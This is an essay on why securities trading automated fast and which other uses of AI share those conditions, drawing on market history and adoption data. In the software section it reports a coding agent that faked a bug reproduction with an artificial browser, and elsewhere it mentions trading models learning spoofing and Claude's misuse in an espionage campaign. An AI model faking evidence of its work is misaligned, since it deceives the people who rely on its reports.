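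Large funds can't simply copy these firms, because fast trading can absorb only a limited amount of money. Brogaard and colleagues put high-frequency firms' revenue from American shares at about $5 billion a year. The EU's main class of retail funds held €10.8 trillion at the end of 2023, so one extra percentage point of return would have been worth €108 billion. Large funds therefore have to hold positions for months or years, and feedback is slowest over those periods.

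### Language models as traders

In October 2025 Nof1, an American start-up, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human approval of individual trades. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up by about 22% and DeepSeek's model by about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, had lost between 31% and 63%. Together the six models lost about 28% of the $60,000.

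The test used real money but was short. Over that period, a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.2, so the ranking is mostly luck. Losses of more than half do suggest that some of the models took far too much risk. All six models are now out of date.

Longer tests have mostly used simulated money. *StockBench* (2025) had agents trade 20 large American companies over four months of 2025, and most did no better than buying and holding the shares. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested published strategies on about 20 years of prices for more than 100 shares. Most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

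Tests on past prices are especially unreliable for language models, because the models may have memorized what happened. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, showed that a model could recall exact values of stock indices and economic statistics from before the end of its training data. A model asked to forecast the 2019 market may therefore be recalling what happened that year. Only prices from after a model's training are a clean test, and companies replace their models every few months, so a model would be out of use long before it had a 16-year record.

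Some strategies can be judged sooner. A model that reads thousands of announcements a day might make enough trades for a firm to learn quickly whether it works. Lopez-Lira and Tang found in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* that a language model's reading of news headlines predicted share returns, but profits shrank as more investors adopted such models.

Live use by large firms is limited. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from November, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This restriction probably applies to unsupervised models, since in 2024 Bridgewater opened a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions, under staff supervision. In the EU survey, agents made up 17% of the 836 uses, and about a tenth of those agents had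 high autonomy. That comes to roughly 14 highly autonomous agents, including those unrelated to trading.

### Explanations, liability and clients

Firms may also be cautious about machine learning because a manager who can't explain a loss may have trouble keeping the client. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that Man Group, a London hedge fund company, had at first kept a machine-learning system away from clients' money because its engineers couldn't explain the trades. The firm then tried the system with a small sum and, after good results, began using it for clients in 2014. By 2015 the system was producing about half of one large fund's profits while controlling a small part of its assets.

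Liability is a more serious obstacle for programs that learn while they trade. The AFM gives the example of a model that has to sell an asset and finds that it can raise the price by posting buy orders first. This is spoofing, the offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, and the model could learn it without anyone intending it to. The AFM holds the firm fully responsible for this, and suggests that firms record each version of a model and each retraining. The Chinese report also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs manipulated prices by reacting to one another, without communicating.

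British officials disagree somewhat about whether AI needs its own rules. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that having a person approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and signalled a need for AI-specific rules (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of quotes, but he did not call for new regulations (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). He compared agents to human employees, whose interests can also differ from their employers'.

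Opacity and liability can't be the whole explanation, because XTX and Hudson River are subject to the same laws against manipulation and their models are no easier to interpret. Unlike most funds, they get quick feedback and mostly trade their own money. But Man Group, which manages clients' money, adopted machine learning after a trial that convinced its managers. This suggests that evidence of profit matters more than whether a firm has clients, though Man Group is only one firm. The two advantages are also hard to separate, because most firms that trade their own money trade fast.

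Clients have given funds little reason to adopt AI quickly. ESMA found that funds advertising AI mostly had net outflows over three years, and did worse on this measure than other funds in nearly every quarter. Firms don't expect much from AI either. In the EU survey, they rated cost savings at 2.1 out of 5 as a driver of their AI spending, and higher revenue at 1.2. Adoption also varies with firm size, as 96% of large firms used AI or planned to, while 65% of the smallest had no AI uses, even in development.

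Managers' own interests may slow adoption further. Most funds charge a percentage of the assets they hold, so a manager earns more by keeping clients than by taking a chance on an unfamiliar method. A manager may also be more likely to be fired for losing money on a model they cannot explain than for losing it on the same popular shares as everyone else.

The index fund shows how much such interests can matter. It also automates the choice of what to own, but it buys the whole market by rule, without making forecasts. Vanguard opened the first one for ordinary American investors in 1976, and index funds' assets passed those of actively managed funds only around the end of 2023, by Morningstar's count. The method was simple and investors could tell within weeks whether a fund was matching its index, but the companies and advisers that sold funds earned more from actively managed ones, which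 charged higher fees.

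## Why securities trading was easy to automate

Index funds show that results which are easy to check don't guarantee quick adoption. Share and futures trading had more in its favour. Ten conditions might explain how fast programs took it over:

- Contracts are identical. Any General Electric share is as good as any other, so software can match buyers with sellers on price and time alone.
- The state of the market already exists as numbers. A program can read an order book without interpreting speech or gestures.
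- A trader can take only a few actions. A program chooses whether to buy, sell or cancel, at what price and in what quantity.
- Firms learn their profit quickly. A market maker can compare each trade with the price a few seconds later.
- Trials are cheap. A firm can try a new rule on 100 shares at a time and switch it off the same day.
- A firm bears most of its own losses. Knight Capital paid for most of its faulty software itself.
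- Entrants can bypass incumbents. A pit trader needed a seat on the exchange, but according to Pirrong, in *Electronic Exchanges Are Inevitable and Beneficial*, anyone with a computer and cash can make a market on a screen.
- The first firm keeps the gain. The second firm to reach an outdated price gets nothing, so waiting is costly.
- Nothing physical stands in the way. Firms had no factory to rebuild, and a bad order injured nobody.
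- Rules favoured automatic quotes, as the SEC's order protection rule did from 2007.

Shares in large American companies met all ten conditions by 2007. Some other financial markets met many of them but automated much later, and these markets help show which conditions mattered.

### Four markets compared

| Market | First electronic system | About half of volume electronic | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|
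| Futures | INTEX, 1984 | 2003, at the Chicago Board of Trade | Nearly all; pits had about 1% of CME Group's futures volume by 2015 |
| Large American stocks | Instinet, 1969 | About 2007, for NYSE-listed stocks | About 80% of share trading, by a 2016 estimate |
| Listed options | OM in Sweden, 1985; the International Securities Exchange (ISE) in America, 2000 | Mid-2000s, in America | Most; floors keep many large packages |
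| US corporate bonds | The NYSE's Automated Bond System, 1977 | 2025, for investment-grade bonds | 53% of investment-grade and 34% of high-yield volume, June 2026 |

Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds unlikely to default and high-yield bonds riskier. The June 2026 figures come from The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026), which reports that 48% of trading in the two groups combined was electronic. The investment-grade share was four points lower in May, so the date given for reaching half is only approximate.

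The half-way dates for stocks and options are estimates. The stock date follows the NYSE's opening of its quotes to machines in late 2006. For options, *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Pirrong, 2003) reported that the main American exchanges still did most of their business on floors, while the ISE was gaining significant market share. The 80% figure for shares comes from *Hanging up the phone* (Bank for International Settlements, 2016) and probably leaves out large orders that brokers still handled by telephone or chat.

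Electronic trades are also less automated in corporate bonds than in the other three markets, where software usually matches the orders. A bond client usually sends a message to several dealers and picks the best reply. Alternative trading systems, the nearest thing to an exchange, handled only 6.9% of American corporate bond volume in the first part of 2025, according to The DESK's *Half of US IG credit e-traded in July* (2025). Corporate bonds are therefore much further behind futures than the table suggests.

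### The same payoff with fewer traders

US government bonds allow a cleaner comparison. The Treasury regularly issues new notes of each maturity, and traders call the newest one "on the run". When the next note comes out, the older one goes "off the run" and its trading volume falls by more than 90%. Both notes have the same borrower, and a dealer can measure the profit on either about equally well.

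Barclay, Hendershott and Kotz (2003), in *Automation versus Intermediation*, studied how dealers traded these notes with one another in the early 2000s. Dealers could use electronic brokers, whose software matched orders, or voice brokers, who took orders by telephone. Electronic brokers handled 80% of trading in on-the-run notes but 12% in off-the-run notes. Volatility, economic news, trade size and the identity of the traders did not explain the difference.

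Voice brokers charged more, but they learned things that no screen displayed. A dealer who wanted to buy a large amount would show only part of it, for fear of pushing the price up. On the telephone, the dealer might tell a trusted broker that there was more to come, and the broker would pass this on only to somebody with a lot to sell. In simplified form, the dealer's choice depends on

cost of a trade = commission + cost of a minute's delay × expected minutes to find a match

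Suppose an electronic broker charges $10, a voice broker charges $30, and each minute of delay costs $5. For a heavily traded note, the electronic broker finds a match in 30 seconds and the voice broker in 15, so the trade costs $12.50 electronically and $31.25 by voice. For a thinly traded note, the electronic broker takes 12 minutes and the voice broker 4, so the trade costs $70 electronically and $50 by voice.

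Currency dealers showed the same pattern. Barclay and colleagues cite evidence that dealers' trading with each other had become almost entirely electronic for dollar-euro and dollar-yen, but not for less active currencies. The number of people trading the same thing varied a great deal across these markets. The payoff was about equally easy to measure in all of them, so measurability explains almost none of the differences.

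### Corporate bonds

A company usually has one main class of shares, but it may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate, repayment date and legal conditions. *Hanging up the phone* names this variety as a key reason electronic trading spread more slowly in bonds. American companies had $11.5 trillion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, according to SIFMA's *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2026), and the research firm Coalition Greenwich counts about 11,000 different bonds trading on an average day.

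The DESK gives a daily volume of $58 billion for June 2026 and an average trade of $448,000, which comes to about 130,000 trades a day, or a dozen for each bond that trades at all. The market maker in Menkveld's study alone made about 1,400 trades a day in each Dutch share. Most bonds trade less often than the average, because trading is concentrated in a few. Mint's *Corporate bond market liquidity expands across US and Europe* reports a Barclays estimate that a company's three busiest bonds account for about 35% of the trading in its investment-grade debt.

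An order book for a typical bond would be almost empty. A firm that posted a bid might wait hours for a seller, with few trades in the meantime to show whether the bid was out of date. It might then have to hold the bond for days. High-frequency firms have little capital for this, so most of the market still depends on dealers who can afford to hold bonds. Profit is also harder to measure, since a dealer who hasn't yet sold a bond has to estimate its price.

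Electronic trading therefore grew through requests for quotes, which don't need a continuous market. A fund that wants to sell $2 million of a bond might ask five dealers at once. If one bids 99.50% of face value and another bids 99.62%, the fund gets $2,400 more than it would have if it had telephoned only the first. Kargar, Lester and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of the Corporate Bond Market*, report that dealers who already hold a lot of a bond are more likely to answer a buyer's request, and that they quote a better price. The client still needs a dealer, and most clients type these requests by hand.

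Large trades moved to electronic trading more slowly. A fund that asks five dealers to bid for $20 million of a bond reveals to the four losing bidders that a big seller is in the market. About 7% of investment-grade trades of $5 million or more went through electronic requests or portfolio trades a little under a decade ago, and about 35% did by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026). In a portfolio trade, a fund sells a list of bonds to one dealer at a single price, which spreads the dealer's risk.

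Relationships give clients another reason to stay with their dealers. The big banks that trade bonds also sell newly issued ones and decide who gets them. In an earlier commentary, Coalition Greenwich wrote that an investor who wanted part of Twitter's new bond issue would get it only by giving the bank enough profitable trading in existing bonds. If a fund receives $10 million of a new bond and the price rises by 0.3%, it makes $30,000. The fund would need more than twelve savings of $2,400 to make up for losing that allocation.

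Some large firms tried to bypass this system. In 2012 BlackRock, the asset manager, announced a platform for matching investors' bond trades, and Goldman Sachs launched one too. A year later BlackRock joined with MarketAxess, an existing bond-trading platform, according to McKinsey. *Hanging up the phone* reported in 2016 that the new platforms had achieved limited success. Trades between dealers and clients still made up 75% of volume in 2025, down from 83.5% in 2017.

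The electronic share of investment-grade trading rose, with pauses, from about 20% in 2015 to about 50% in 2025. The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon* quotes Coalition Greenwich describing "a stair-step approach to growth", including a flat stretch from 2015 to 2017. Kargar and colleagues estimate with a theoretical model that electronic trading meaningfully reduced bid-ask spreads, so customers stood to gain by moving sooner.

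### Two ways to count the lag

The diffusion lag can be measured from the first electronic system or from the first serious competitive threat to the people who ran the old market.

| Market | From the first system to half of volume | From the first serious threat to half of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in Chicago | 19 years, from INTEX (1984) | 5 years, from the emptying of London's Bund pit (1998) |
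| NYSE-listed stocks | About 38 years, from Instinet (1969) | About 3 years, from the SEC's proposal to stop protecting slow quotes (2004) |
| American listed options | About 20 years, from OM (1985) | About 5 years, from the ISE (2000) |
| US investment-grade bonds | 48 years, from the Automated Bond System (1977) | No clear threat; 13 years from the platforms of 2012 |

Counting from the threat measures how fast a market changes once its customers can leave, whereas counting from the first system also includes years when poor software, the law or brokers' fears delayed screen trading.

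One flaw in the second column is that a threat looks serious partly because it succeeded. Members of the New York exchange treated the Cincinnati exchange as a threat when its share of trading approached 5% in the 1980s, but they outlasted it by about twenty years. Measuring from then would remove most of the difference between the columns for stocks.

It is fairer to measure the lag from a starting point that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as when an electronic rival first takes a fifth of the trading in an incumbent's main product. Frankfurt nearly reached a fifth of Bund trading in July 1991 and matched London around the end of 1997, a lag of about six years. In crude oil, ICE passed a fifth within months of entering in 2006, and NYMEX quickly agreed to put its contracts on Globex, a lag of under a year. The corporate bond market has no starting date by this measure, because no rival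 outside the dealers' network has come close to a fifth.

The length of the transition also depends on the end date chosen. Counting from Nasdaq's first screens, it lasted forty-four years if it ended when the Board of Trade's pits closed, but thirty-two if it ended when screens overtook the pits.

### Which conditions were necessary

Corporate bond dealers, like futures traders, choose among a few actions, bear most of their own losses and have no patients to protect. Because the two markets share these conditions, comparing them can't test whether the conditions sped up automation. The conditions may help explain why finance automated faster than medicine, but not why futures automated faster than bonds.

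A continuous order book run by programs seems to require frequent trading in the same item. Identical contracts matter mainly because they concentrate trading. Notes from the same off-the-run issue are identical, yet dealers went back to trading them by telephone. Full automation also seems to require numerical information, since voice brokers survived where useful information wasn't on the screen. Partial automation requires neither, as requests for quotes show.

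Automation did not always require new rivals. Focus lists 85 stock exchanges that became fully electronic between 1980 and 2007, and about 80% of them were existing exchanges that converted. Rivals mattered more in London and Chicago, where the members owned the exchange and risked losing their work.

An exchange that converts to screens also avoids the problem that helped keep Bund trading in London. A trader who moves to a new market alone finds few people to trade with. When France's futures exchange opened screens beside its own pits in 1998, all the trading moved to the screens within two weeks, according to Pirrong's 2003 paper. Because one exchange ran both systems, traders did not have to join a new market or persuade their brokers to use it.

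The other conditions mostly made adoption faster. Toronto and Tokyo closed their floors without a rule like the SEC's, which favoured automatic quotes. Rewards for being first drove the race to cut delay, but half of investment-grade bond trading became electronic even though microseconds hardly matter there. Small trials are harder in bonds, because a firm may be unable to quickly sell a bond it bought as an experiment, but dealers have still automated many of their quotes.

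Firms in all four markets count their profits in money, but the time from the first system to half of trading volume ranged from 19 to 48 years. A measurable payoff therefore explains little of the difference in speed. It may still have been necessary for automation in all four markets, but testing that would require a field where results are hard to measure.

### Was the list fitted to one success?

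A list of features drawn from a successful case will always fit that case. With ten conditions and only four markets, a pattern could also easily be coincidence.

One check is to predict how markets outside the table rank by their share of electronic trading. American municipal bonds, which states and cities issue, come in many small issues that seldom trade, so they should be less electronic than corporate bonds. Treasuries trade far more, so they should be more electronic. The Bond Buyer (2026) reports that nearly 21% of municipal bond volume was electronic in the first quarter of 2026, and Jakubowski (2026), in *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge*, gives 61% for Treasuries in October. These figures match the predicted order, but they support only the condition about frequent trading. They are also weak evidence about how quickly trading becomes electronic.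 *Hanging up the phone* put the Treasury share at 70% ten years earlier, though the two estimates may not count the same trades.

European government bonds are evidence against this list of reasons. They are standard, simple and often heavily traded, and they once traded on the same exchanges as shares. Yet MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues (2020) interviewed 321 people in the markets for *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?* and found almost no high-frequency trading in these bonds. In US Treasuries, fast firms had transformed trading between dealers but had made little progress in trading between dealers and clients.

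MacKenzie and colleagues hypothesize that governments made the difference between the share and bond markets. Regulators opened share trading to challengers because they wanted competition or, in Europe, a single capital market. But the same governments needed dealers to bid at their bond auctions, and were unsure how high-frequency trading would affect their ability to borrow. If they are right, a market can meet most of the technical conditions for automation and still change slowly because a powerful customer is content with the people who run it.

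Automation produced some of the conditions that are supposed to explain it. Fast programs rely on three features of American share trading that MacKenzie, in *Material Signals*, traces to particular conflicts in the industry's history rather than to the nature of shares. Traders in a futures pit communicated largely by shouts and gestures until an electronic order book replaced these with numbers. Someone looking for markets to automate in 1980 could easily have decided that a pit depended too much on people for a machine to take over.

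Corporate bonds may be changing in the same way. EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened as U.S. Investment-Grade Inactivity Fell* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that the share of American investment-grade bonds that did not trade in a given week fell from 30% in 2016 to 10% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the electronic share of trading more than doubled. Coalition Greenwich's *Why dealers are net short corporate bonds* (2026) calls electronic trading "both a cause and effect of volume growth". Another cause was that mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, which trade more often than insurers and pension funds, raised their share of corporate and foreign bonds from 9.5% in 2000 to 23% in 2025.

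## Which uses of AI share the conditions found in trading

Economists and AI researchers have argued since at least 2017 that computers take over tasks whose results people can check. This explains much of what AI has learned to do, but less about how quickly firms hand that work to computers, as the cases of corporate bonds and index funds showed.

### Tasks a machine can practise

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) lists eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, with many digital examples and clear feedback on a stated goal. It should not need long chains of reasoning, a detailed explanation of each decision, perfect accuracy or physical dexterity. The learned pattern should change slowly compared with the arrival of new data. Spam filtering meets this last criterion even though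 spammers keep changing their methods, because so much new e-mail arrives.

A program that quotes share prices for seconds at a time meets all eight criteria. A fund that holds shares for a year fails the last one, because the patterns it relies on may fade too soon. The criterion about reasoning is out of date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that training language models on automatically checked math and code puzzles had led them to break problems into steps.

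Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, uses checkability to estimate how much AI will add to productivity in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). His method multiplies two numbers:

gain over ten years = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

He thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success, so a program can do little more than imitate people. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to about 0.53%. The total is probably too low, because his list of affected tasks relies on judgements from 2023, before programs could write software largely unaided. The distinction between easy and hard tasks doesn't depend on that list.

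Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a result easy to check: everyone agrees what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asks whether a program can restart a task, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. He writes that older software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. The Coca-Cola selling instruction was an example of the older kind, and XTX Markets' price forecasts are an example of the newer kind.

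A fund's daily profit lacks Wei's fourth property, low noise. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, as programmers do when they write tests in advance. Electronic order books similarly made trading easier to check by replacing shouted orders with numerical data.

Wei and Karpathy describe how easily a laboratory can train a program, but whether a hospital or a bank uses it is a separate decision. In a later interview that xskill summarised, Karpathy added that a model's skill also depends on how much attention laboratories give a task in training, so progress on even a checkable task may be delayed if no laboratory makes it a priority.

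### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come closest to a theory of adoption. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Because automation gets cheaper as computing does but checking depends on people's time, they expect more and more tasks to be cheap to automate and too expensive to check.

Suppose a person does a task for $100 without errors. A program does it for $1 but makes a mistake one time in twenty, and each mistake costs $3,000. The firm using the program pays $300 of that, and other people pay the rest. Checking the program's work would cost $120.

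| Choice | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $100 | $100 |
| The program does it and a person checks | $121 | $121 |
| The program does it unchecked | $1 + $15 = $16 | $1 + $150 = $151 |

The firm saves $84 by replacing the person with an unchecked program, but this leaves society as a whole $51 worse off. If the firm had to pay for all its mistakes, it would keep the person. Knight Capital came close to paying for all of its mistakes, unlike the market makers who stopped quoting during the Flash Crash.

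Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to check by doing the routine work that programs now do. Using one AI system to check another can fail if both miss the same errors. This is all theory, and they write about its consequences with much more confidence than a model can justify. But it suggests that firms will adopt AI quickly both where checking costs little and where somebody else bears the losses from errors.

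### Eight kinds of work compared

The table scores eight kinds of work on five of the conditions that stock trading met. "Quick result" means that the user learns within days whether a piece of work succeeded. "Cheap mistakes" refers to the cost to the user, and "no gatekeeper" means that no profession, regulator or system owner has to approve use of the program.

| Work | Many similar digital cases | Quick result | Cheap mistakes | No gatekeeper | Speed beats rivals |
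|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding for online ads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Setting prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Cyber attack | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing software | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Customer service | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Cyber defence | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Medical diagnosis | Yes, for images | No | No | No | No |
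| Legal work | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

These scores are judgements, and anyone making them today already knows roughly where AI has spread, which could influence the scores. The adoption figures for the eight fields measure different things, such as money, lines of code or firms, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

### Ads and prices

Online advertising is the use of AI most similar to share trading. When somebody opens an app, an auction chooses the ad in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to bid, so software does the bidding. The advertiser sets a budget and a target cost, such as $20 per sale. If the software estimates that one click in fifty will lead to a sale, it bids 40 cents a click.

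Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told investors in October 2025 that advertisers were spending more than $60 billion a year through the company's fully automated advertising tools. Meta's advertising revenue was then about $200 billion a year, so these tools handled roughly 30% of it. Much of the rest also goes through automated auctions, but people choose the audience or the images.

Automated ad-bidding programs count sales that follow a click, whether or not the ad caused them. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested the difference by turning off the ads eBay showed to people who searched for its name. Almost all of those people reached eBay anyway through the free results. Advertisers still kept automating their bids. The volume-weighted average price has a similar weakness as a measure of brokers' performance.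 A number that buyer and seller both accept seems to be enough to get a task automated, even when it measures the customer's gain badly.

Pricing has similarly quick feedback but has been automated less evenly. For decades, airlines have used software to adjust fares, yet Delta's president told investors in July 2025 that a newer AI system set only about 3% of the airline's domestic fares. Delta aimed for 20% by the end of that year.

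A seller can try a new price for a day at little cost, but needs much longer to see how rivals respond. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper on German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both used pricing software and did not change if only one did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it. Some US states have started to restrict shared pricing tools. In 2025, New York banned software that coordinates landlords' rents, and a California law in force since January 2026 makes it easier to sue over shared pricing programs.

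### Software: lines, releases and downloads

Programmers get quicker feedback than most office workers, because code either runs or fails, and AI companies report using AI heavily to write their own code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In October 2025 Alphabet's finance chief said that AI generated nearly half of Google's code, which engineers then reviewed. Both companies sell the tools they are praising, and "written by AI" can mean anything from an accepted suggestion to a program written entirely by AI. Even so, a rise from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months is roughly as fast as London's Bund pit emptied, and much faster than most changes in trading.

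Lines of code are more like a trading firm's messages than its profit, because they measure activity rather than results. Nasdaq's customers went from sending one order per trade to sending fifty, and nobody considered this a fifty-fold gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

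Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, would expect this, since they think AI shortens only the middle of a job that also includes deciding what to build and delivering it. Suppose writing code takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and AI makes it five times as fast. The project then takes 76 hours, so the team can finish about 32% more projects in a year. That is close to the measured rise in releases, though the result depends on the assumed split of hours.

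None of the three measures directly measures the payoff. A release may be trivial, and companies use much valuable software internally, so it never appears in public download counts. Downloads come closest to showing what users want, but people have limited time for new programs, so more releases may mostly compete for the same users. Releases may also catch up with coding activity after a delay. For a company, the payoff is profit, which arrives months or years after the code and depends on many other things.

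Programmers are not reliable judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced developers. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since. METR has struggled to repeat the test because, as arpitrage reports, developers now often refuse to work without AI. Their refusal is strong evidence that they find AI useful, but it prevents the comparison needed to measure the benefit.

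Quality is harder to measure than speed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Coding sped up sharply at first, but the gain soon faded, while the code remained more complex and continued to trigger more warnings from automatic checkers.

Tests help only if they measure the right thing. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a coding agent that produced a video of a bug it claimed to have reproduced. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser to fake the result. Keles doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system, so even when code passes its tests, the choice of what to test remains a human judgement. Anthropic's response is to check more,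 and Boris Cherny, who works on its coding tools, wants a higher bar for Claude's code than for a person's. Willison (2026) quotes his list of safeguards, which includes tests, security reviews and programs that look for crashes every day. Much of that checking is automated, often with Claude, and Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots in such cases.

### Attack and defence

An attacker learns within seconds whether a stolen password works, loses little if it doesn't, and needs nobody's permission to try. Other people bear the damage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also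 reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This is one campaign, described by the company whose product the attackers used, and it can't show how common such attacks are.

Defenders can automate the search for weaknesses almost as easily as attackers can. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in August 2025, programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and the programs repaired 43 of them. But somebody then has to install each repair on every affected machine without breaking it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in their network-edge devices, and took a median of 32 days to do so. A defender also can't easily tell whether a month without breaches is due to a good system or a lack of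 attacks.

Cyberattack and defence require nearly the same technical skills, so they differ in speed because of the conditions around them. An attacker resembles a firm entering an electronic market, while a company's security team has to persuade colleagues to change systems they depend on.

### Customer service, medicine and law

Customer service produces many recorded conversations, and managers already count how many problems each worker resolves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and newer workers gained the most.

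In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant, launched a month earlier, was handling two thirds of customer chats. In May 2025, its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people for this work again. It kept the assistant, and by November credited it with the work of 853 full-time staff. Klarna could count closed chats immediately, but it took more than a year to respond to the effect on customers.

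In medicine, results are slow to arrive. The Swedish trial MASAI assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI, which cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The main question was how many cancers would appear between one screening and the next, so the researchers had to wait two years after the last woman's scan. They reported in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began, that 1.55 of these cancers appeared per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

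The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, most of them for reading images, but hospitals don't necessarily use every authorised device. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of doctors said they had used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Many used it for notes and other paperwork, where a doctor can check the result immediately.

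Legal tasks also differ in how easy they are to check. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrast sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers, with preparing a court filing, on which reasonable lawyers disagree. Thomson Reuters found in 2025 that 26% of legal organisations used generative AI, up from 14% a year before. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had invented. Such material is easy to check, but some lawyers evidently didn't check it.

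Law also has a version of trading's speed race. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Justin Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents cheaply, each may produce more of them, and clients may save little. Lawyers and doctors also have more say over the rules of their work than programmers do, much as Chicago's floor traders had a say over theirs.

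The order of the fields in the table roughly matches their order of adoption, with two clear exceptions. Adoption in software has been faster than its place in the table would predict, perhaps because the people who build AI are programmers and test it on their own work. Adoption of AI pricing has been slower, at least at Delta, although it meets more of the conditions.

### The average firm

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI in any part of their business. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach half. It could get there sooner if adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as is common with new technologies.

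The survey counts a two-person plumbing business and a bank as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The same method applied to trading in 2007 would have counted hardly any finance firms as high-frequency traders, even though a few dozen such firms did much of the volume. Finance is again ahead of the average. In a survey cited by arpitrage, the share of finance firms investing in AI rose from 59% in 2025 to 82% in 2026.

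Part of the delay comes from managers not knowing where AI would help. In an experiment that arpitrage describes, researchers told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups that were told found 44% more uses for AI. Another paper in the same notes, by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, explains that reorganising matters because AI saves most when a firm can run several easy steps together, and little when a person has to step in between them. Electronic exchanges ran the steps of a trade together, whereas orders sent through the NYSE's DOT system still had to wait for a specialist.

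### Fast or slow

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI should be compared with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years, rather than with personal computers. It adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. Both points are reasonable, though people could start using a smartphone without their employer reorganising anything.

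The same critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, and objects mainly to the word "normal". The critic argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about the institutions and little evidence about the technology. Trading partly supports this, since the long delay in Chicago had more to do with members' votes than with the quality of the screens.

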